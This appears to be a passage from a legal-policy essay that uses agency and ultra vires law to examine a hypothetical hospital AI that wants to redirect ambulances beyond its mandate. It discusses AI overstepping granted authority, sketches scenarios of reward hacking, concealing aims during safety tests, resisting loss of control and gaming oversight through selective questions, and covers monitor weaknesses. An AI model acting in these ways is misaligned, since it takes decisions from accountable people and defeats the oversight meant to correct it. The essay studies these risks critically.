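An AI is not an agent in the legal sense, because under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* only people and bodies with legal capacity can be agents. Lawyers have still borrowed from agency law to think about AI. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) treats agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, not as law that applies directly to AI. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that such work relies heavily on the common law of agency and leaves out civil, religious, customary and international law. Applying the reasoning of ultra vires and major-questions cases to the ambulances is a further step, but the judges in those cases dealt more often with delegates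 who did good outside their powers.

A judge in an English council case would ask whether editing the ambulance page was incidental to running appointments. Sending reminders and checking doctors' rotas clearly would be. Ambulances have some connection with appointments too, because a crowded emergency department pulls doctors out of their clinics. But convenience was not enough in *Hazell*, and in *Allerdale* the existence of another way to do the job counted against the council. This city already has an ambulance service that decides where ambulances go.

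The power is also not listed. If the hospitals had told the AI to "improve the health of the city", the AI would have a better argument, much like the argument that "general Welfare" is a power of Congress. Jefferson and Madison would have replied that such a power makes the rest of the list unnecessary.

By the money at stake, editing a web page is not remotely major. The judges in the older cases, who cared more about the kind of power than its cost, would be more suspicious. The AI would turn from a booking clerk into an ambulance dispatcher, and people could die if it was wrong. (Ordinary people might be more lenient, as most were about the trip to the amusement park. But the babysitter was spending the parent's money on the parent's children, and the ambulances belong to somebody else.)

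The hospital managers who engaged the AI could not approve the change, beforehand or by ratification, because they do not run the ambulances. The ambulance service could approve it. Its duty manager is at a desk day and night, and the AI can send her the figures in seconds. A plea of necessity would therefore fail for the same reason the railway's did in the case of the rotting tomatoes, which was that nobody had tried to ask.

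### What competence changes

The argument from error gets weaker as the AI's judgment improves. If a harmful diversion again does ten times as much damage as a good one does good, the city benefits overall as long as fewer than one diversion in eleven is harmful. A booking clerk with a hunch about ambulances would probably cause harm more often than that, but an AI that has analysed every journey of the past five years might do so far less often.

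The difficulty is knowing that it would pass. Suppose the city lets the AI divert ambulances on trial, and the first 32 diversions all turn out well. If one diversion in eleven were really harmful, the chance of such a run would be

(10 / 11)³² ≈ 0.05,

so the trial would be fairly good evidence that the AI is reliable enough. If a harmful diversion did a hundred times as much damage as a good one did good, the city would need about 300 good ones in a row for equally strong evidence. Both figures assume that somebody can tell a good diversion from a bad one, which is hard when a patient who died at the further hospital might have died at the nearer one too. They also assume that the AI behaves after the trial as it did during it. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of ways to build legal ideas into AI systems, cite studies in which such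 systems recognized safety tests and sometimes concealed that their aims were not the intended ones.

If nobody can check the AI's reliability from outside, the argument from error still applies almost in full, because the city has to treat this AI as no better than the average system that could have produced the same record. Other cities may also be using copies of it. A flaw in the model would then send ambulances the wrong way in all of them at once, whereas human clerks would make different mistakes in different cities.

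Judges distrusted officials partly because people like to extend their own power. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), which applies the law and economics of agency to AI, found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. Kolt thought many of their failures came from incompetence, not disloyalty. But an AI can be biased without being ambitious. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game. It kept circling the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

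The hospital AI has good data on survival and waiting times, but it may have none on how long an ambulance crew stuck across town will take to reach its next patient, or on the child whose parents cannot get to the more distant hospital. It would then overrate its own plan without any intent to mislead, and getting better at improving the outcomes it measures would not help. An outsider who cannot inspect the AI also cannot tell what it has left out.

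The argument from ownership holds however competent the AI is. Ten more minutes in an ambulance is worse for some patients, and somebody has to decide how much delay they should accept so that others live. A perfect forecast of deaths would help with that decision but not settle it. The ambulance service makes the decision now and answers for it to an elected council.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make this link for AI in government. They argue that officials act legitimately only when they use powers the people have granted by law. They cite Alexander Hamilton, who read federal powers broadly but still wrote that a delegate's act is void if it is "contrary to the tenor of the commission under which it is exercised". Their main worry is an AI that obeys a lawless official too readily. The hospital AI has the opposite fault, since it would go around the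 responsible officials for the public's good, but the principle applies to both.

Secrecy or obscurity makes the ownership problem worse by hindering ratification. A council that could not find out why the AI chose these diversions, or how often it was wrong, would not fully understand what it was approving.

Recovering delegated power is also a problem, though not because of the veto, which was Justice Gorsuch's concern about the President. An appointments AI has no veto, and the hospitals could cancel its access tomorrow. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from economists between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's decision carried out. After two years of successful diversions, the ambulance service might have let its experienced dispatchers go, and the hospitals would have planned their wards around the new pattern. The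 council would still have the right to take the decision back, but nobody would be ready to make it.

Competence counts against the AI here, because people would come to depend on a good dispatcher, whereas they would soon get rid of a bad one. They also run a risk if they cannot tell how the AI would react to losing the job, since a system that would hand back control and one that would resist may behave identically until somebody tries to take control back.

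The argument from process is somewhat weaker for an AI, which could prepare a proposal with maps and figures for every district overnight, much faster than a legislature could debate one. But the AI can't supply what only other people know. A dispatcher may know that the road to the quieter hospital floods, or that the hospital's only stroke specialist is away until Monday. If the AI recalculates every few minutes, the city also loses the stability that Gorsuch valued in legislation, because crews and families never know where the next ambulance will go. When nobody can check the AI directly, a written proposal that has withstood objections from sceptical dispatchers may be the best available evidence that the AI is reliable.

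### Stopping an ambulance

After the House of Lords held Hammersmith's swaps void, councils and banks could repay one another. But if the AI had hired a private ambulance firm to take the patient to the further hospital, a judge could still rule on the contract but couldn't undo the journey or its effect on the patient. Limits on an AI that acts in the physical world therefore have to take effect before it acts, unless somebody can reverse the act in time. For example, if the AI wrongly moves an appointment from Tuesday to Friday, staff who notice on Monday can easily move it back.

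O'Keefe and colleagues prefer building limits into AI agents to punishing breaches afterwards. They compare AI agents with companies and governments, which the law also controls partly by design, for example by granting company charters only for lawful purposes. Their example of a built-in limit is the speed bump, which works without a policeman. Before an AI system is deployed in high-stakes government work, they would require a test of how well it follows the law. They are less certain about private uses. The proposal is still under discussion. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes a meeting of more than forty scholars and is not meant to record a consensus.

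That proposal concerns breaches of the law in general, but the same reasoning applies to the limits of a grant of authority. If the hospitals had never given the AI access to the ambulance page, it could not have used the page, and nobody would have to punish it.

But a missing permission blocks good edits as well as bad ones. A court that examines an act afterwards can leave a useful rule in force for a while or protect people who relied on it. Designers have to build in some of that flexibility beforehand, such as a quick way for the duty manager to unlock the page.

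Modern company law deals with overreach largely by making directors pay for it. This is unlikely to work on an AI. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who point out that robots "don't necessarily care about money". Engineers could perhaps build an AI that does, but Kolt also quotes Matthew Oliver's objection that an AI with its own finances to protect would have the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Similarly, an AI that feared losing its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

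People can still be liable, and if the hospitals or the developer must pay for a bad diversion, they have a reason to choose a careful AI and to watch it. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt this is enough, because an AI's unlawful acts may be hard to detect, their effects may be hard to prove, and the public body that used it may be immune from lawsuits.

The lack of personal risk also undermines the tradition of breaking the law and admitting it. Jefferson's officer and Dicey's minister had reason to be nearly certain before they acted, because they were risking their own careers and property. An AI that diverted the ambulances and then confessed fully would risk only other people's careers and property. Its confession would help the ambulance service put things right, but it would not be evidence that the AI had hesitated before acting.

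### Who interprets the mandate?

All delegates have to interpret their instructions before acting, as the mine manager in *Hawtayne v Bourne* and the CDC did. Both knew that someone else might later read the same words and disagree.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account of contracts depends on this outside reader. No contract covers everything, and people sign incomplete ones because they expect a neutral process to fill the gaps. Their example is a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. When a vase appears in her path, she walks round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows her employer would blame her for breaking it and a court might make her pay. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase.

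They also give a version that favours the ambulance plan, in which the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need and nobody cares about the vase. But in another version the vase is sacred, and the patients believe breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. The robot cannot get all of these right with a general rule such as "disturb as little as possible". It has to predict how the people concerned would judge the act, and the hospital AI has never asked the ambulance service for its view.

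Designers can influence how an AI reads its instructions, and Kolt and colleagues include the method of interpretation among the choices designers have to make. An AI that sticks closely to the text would deal only with "appointments". One that looks to the purpose might reason that appointments exist so that people get treatment in time, and conclude that its authority covers the ambulances too. Kolt and colleagues suggest that courts' rules of interpretation could help AI systems apply ambiguous principles, such as those in Anthropic's constitution, and that a store of earlier decisions could guide later ones. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) would use agency law to improve the training itself. These methods may well make an AI's readings more consistent, but they do not make it independent, since it could consistently read its instructions in its own favour.

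A second AI could act as the judge and would easily keep up, but Kolt warns that AI monitors are open to the same faults as the agents they watch. The problem may also grow if AI systems help to shape the rules that bind them. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects advanced AI systems to write, interpret and enforce laws as well as being subject to them. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a textbook by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who thinks human decision-makers have to stay involved because the law is legitimate only when its interpreters are democratically accountable.

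For the hospitals, the independent judge could simply be a named official at the ambulance service who rules on borderline requests. The AI would have to follow those rulings in later, similar cases.

### Three ways to write the mandate

The hospitals could give the AI a closed list of powers, a general purpose with whatever powers it implies, or a general purpose with a rule to ask before anything major. The three designs would treat the same acts differently:

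| Act | Closed list | General purpose with implied powers | Ask before anything major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebook patients when a doctor is ill | Allowed, if somebody listed it | Allowed | Allowed without asking |
| Cancel a day of routine clinics to free staff for a crowded emergency department | Allowed only if the list covers it | Probably allowed | The AI asks the hospitals |
| Redirect ambulances | Not allowed | Arguable | The AI asks the ambulance service |

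A closed list is the easiest to check, and technicians can turn most of it into permissions on the account. Its weakness is that it leaves out whatever the hospitals forgot. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable, both in contracts and in instructions to machines. An AI with a very strict list might refuse to book patients into a clinic that opened after the list was written. The history of company law suggests that irritated managers would then keep adding items until the list limited very little.

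A general purpose avoids those refusals, but how much it authorizes depends on who reads it. A human clerk told to do whatever helps patients see a doctor promptly would probably never notice the connection with ambulances. A good AI would notice it, and a better one might also find connections with bus timetables, housing and the council's budget. The same instruction therefore gives a more capable delegate more power, even though the hospitals never decided to grant it.

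In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between two kinds of AI. A "genie" carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a "sovereign" has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad aims. He thought the difference was smaller than it looks, because a useful genie has to work out what its user meant, and one that does this very well is close to being a sovereign. His point applies to the closed list too, though he was not writing about legal powers. An AI that reads "move appointments" sensibly is already relying on some idea of what the hospitals want. Bostrom also described a genie that would show its user the likely results of a command and wait for confirmation, and noted that a sovereign could have the same feature.

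The rule to ask is the closest of the three to the major-questions doctrine, but it can burden staff with too many questions. If the AI makes 2,000 booking decisions a day and asks about one in fifty, staff need two hours to answer 40 questions at three minutes each. If it asks about one in ten, they need ten hours, which is more than a full-time job. Kolt notes that human agents also sometimes have a duty to seek clarification, and that each question reduces the benefit of delegating.

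A rough test is to ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the AI has guessed wrongly, *L* the loss if it has, and *c* the cost of the question. Suppose a question uses £5 of staff time and a wrongly moved appointment costs £50. Asking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 10 per cent. If a wrong diversion could cost a life, which the city values at £2 million, asking is worthwhile even when the chance of a mistake is one in 400,000. The test leaves out the harm that waiting might do, and it depends on the AI's own estimate of *p*, which may be too low. The hospitals would do better to name the acts that always need a question, starting with those that are dangerous or hard to reverse.

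A grantor can also learn something about an AI from the questions it asks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, tentatively, that an AI's willingness to seek human input could be a sign that it shares its users' aims, because an AI with different aims loses more when a person overrules it. They add that a cunning system could exploit this by asking often about things on which everyone agrees and staying quiet about the rest. Forty questions a day about appointment times would therefore not show that an AI shares its users' aims if it never mentioned the ambulances.

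The hospitals could combine these designs by listing the AI's main powers, allowing small incidental steps, and having it send anything else to a named person. The ambulance service could also grant a narrow power in advance, as Justice Jackson thought legislatures should do for emergencies. For example, the AI might be allowed to divert up to three ambulances once a department's waiting time passed four hours. The power would then lapse until the duty manager renewed it.

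Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, offer a way to decide which AI systems should get such a power. They study AI agents that use people's accounts on digital platforms. They favour giving protected access to agents that meet checkable standards, such as keeping records and stopping when the user withdraws permission, and letting the platform refuse all others, rather than leaving the decision to either the platform or the user. An ambulance service could open its page on similar terms. But certification works best for things an inspector can verify, and it is much easier to certify that an AI keeps a log than that its judgement about ambulances is sound.

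### If the answer is slow, or wrong

There is a strong case for the AI simply editing the page. Twenty-five people a year are dying because of a rule about who may change a website. If the ambulance service takes three months to consider the plan, about six more will die. The service and the hospitals may each insist that the other should decide. Or the council may reject the plan for a bad reason, perhaps because the quieter hospital is in a wealthy district whose residents don't want more ambulances. Many people would admire a nurse who broke a rule to save six lives, and an AI with a long and well-checked record might deserve more trust than one nurse. The complaint that this literature neglects civil law also has some force here, since German law is more favorable to uninvited helpers than English law is.

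The German rules would not help the AI much, however. They do not let a helper give orders to someone else's ambulances, and they require him to report to the owner promptly, which the AI could do at once.

Slow approval is mainly a reason to speed up approval. The council could let the duty manager approve a one-week trial on her own authority. The AI could keep making its case through the hospitals, with a new estimate each week of the harm caused by the delay. Some people may still die while the officials argue, and anyone who defends the limit has to accept that.

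In return, they get protection against cases that look the same but are not. A faulty AI would claim that its plan saves lives just as confidently as a sound one, and so would a sound AI working from false data. Somebody who wanted to keep emergency patients away from a particular hospital could feed the AI false bed counts, and this would work much better if the AI acted on its conclusions without asking anyone.

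An unjust grantor is a harder case, but refusing an order is different from taking over a decision. An agent has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction, and O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to refuse such instructions. They imagine a prison warden who permanently damages a prisoner's eyesight by forging a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine. An AI in the prison pharmacy that spotted the forgery and kept supplying the medicine would be doing its own job. Likewise, if the council told the hospital AI to put patients of one race at the back of the queue, the AI could refuse without any power over ambulances.

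But the council's decision to spare the wealthy district may be unjust and still lawful. To override it, the AI would need a standard of justice, which would come largely from the company that trained it. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to developers' values for this reason. They admit that the law's legitimacy is imperfect, but developers are a very small, unelected part of the population. This is a good argument if the people who suffer can vote the council out. If they cannot, as in a city under military rule, the limit on the AI's authority would simply protect a bad decision.

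A sudden emergency differs from a standing improvement. Suppose a fire closes the nearest emergency department at three in the morning, the status page still lists it as open, and the duty manager does not answer. An ambulance is four minutes away. The edit is small, the ambulance service would plainly want it, and there is no time to find anyone else. These facts nearly meet the English conditions for agency of necessity. Kolt notes a similar rule in the *Restatement*, under which an agent who cannot reach the principal in an emergency may appoint a subagent. The AI should mark that one department as closed, tell the ambulance service immediately, and leave the rest of the page alone.
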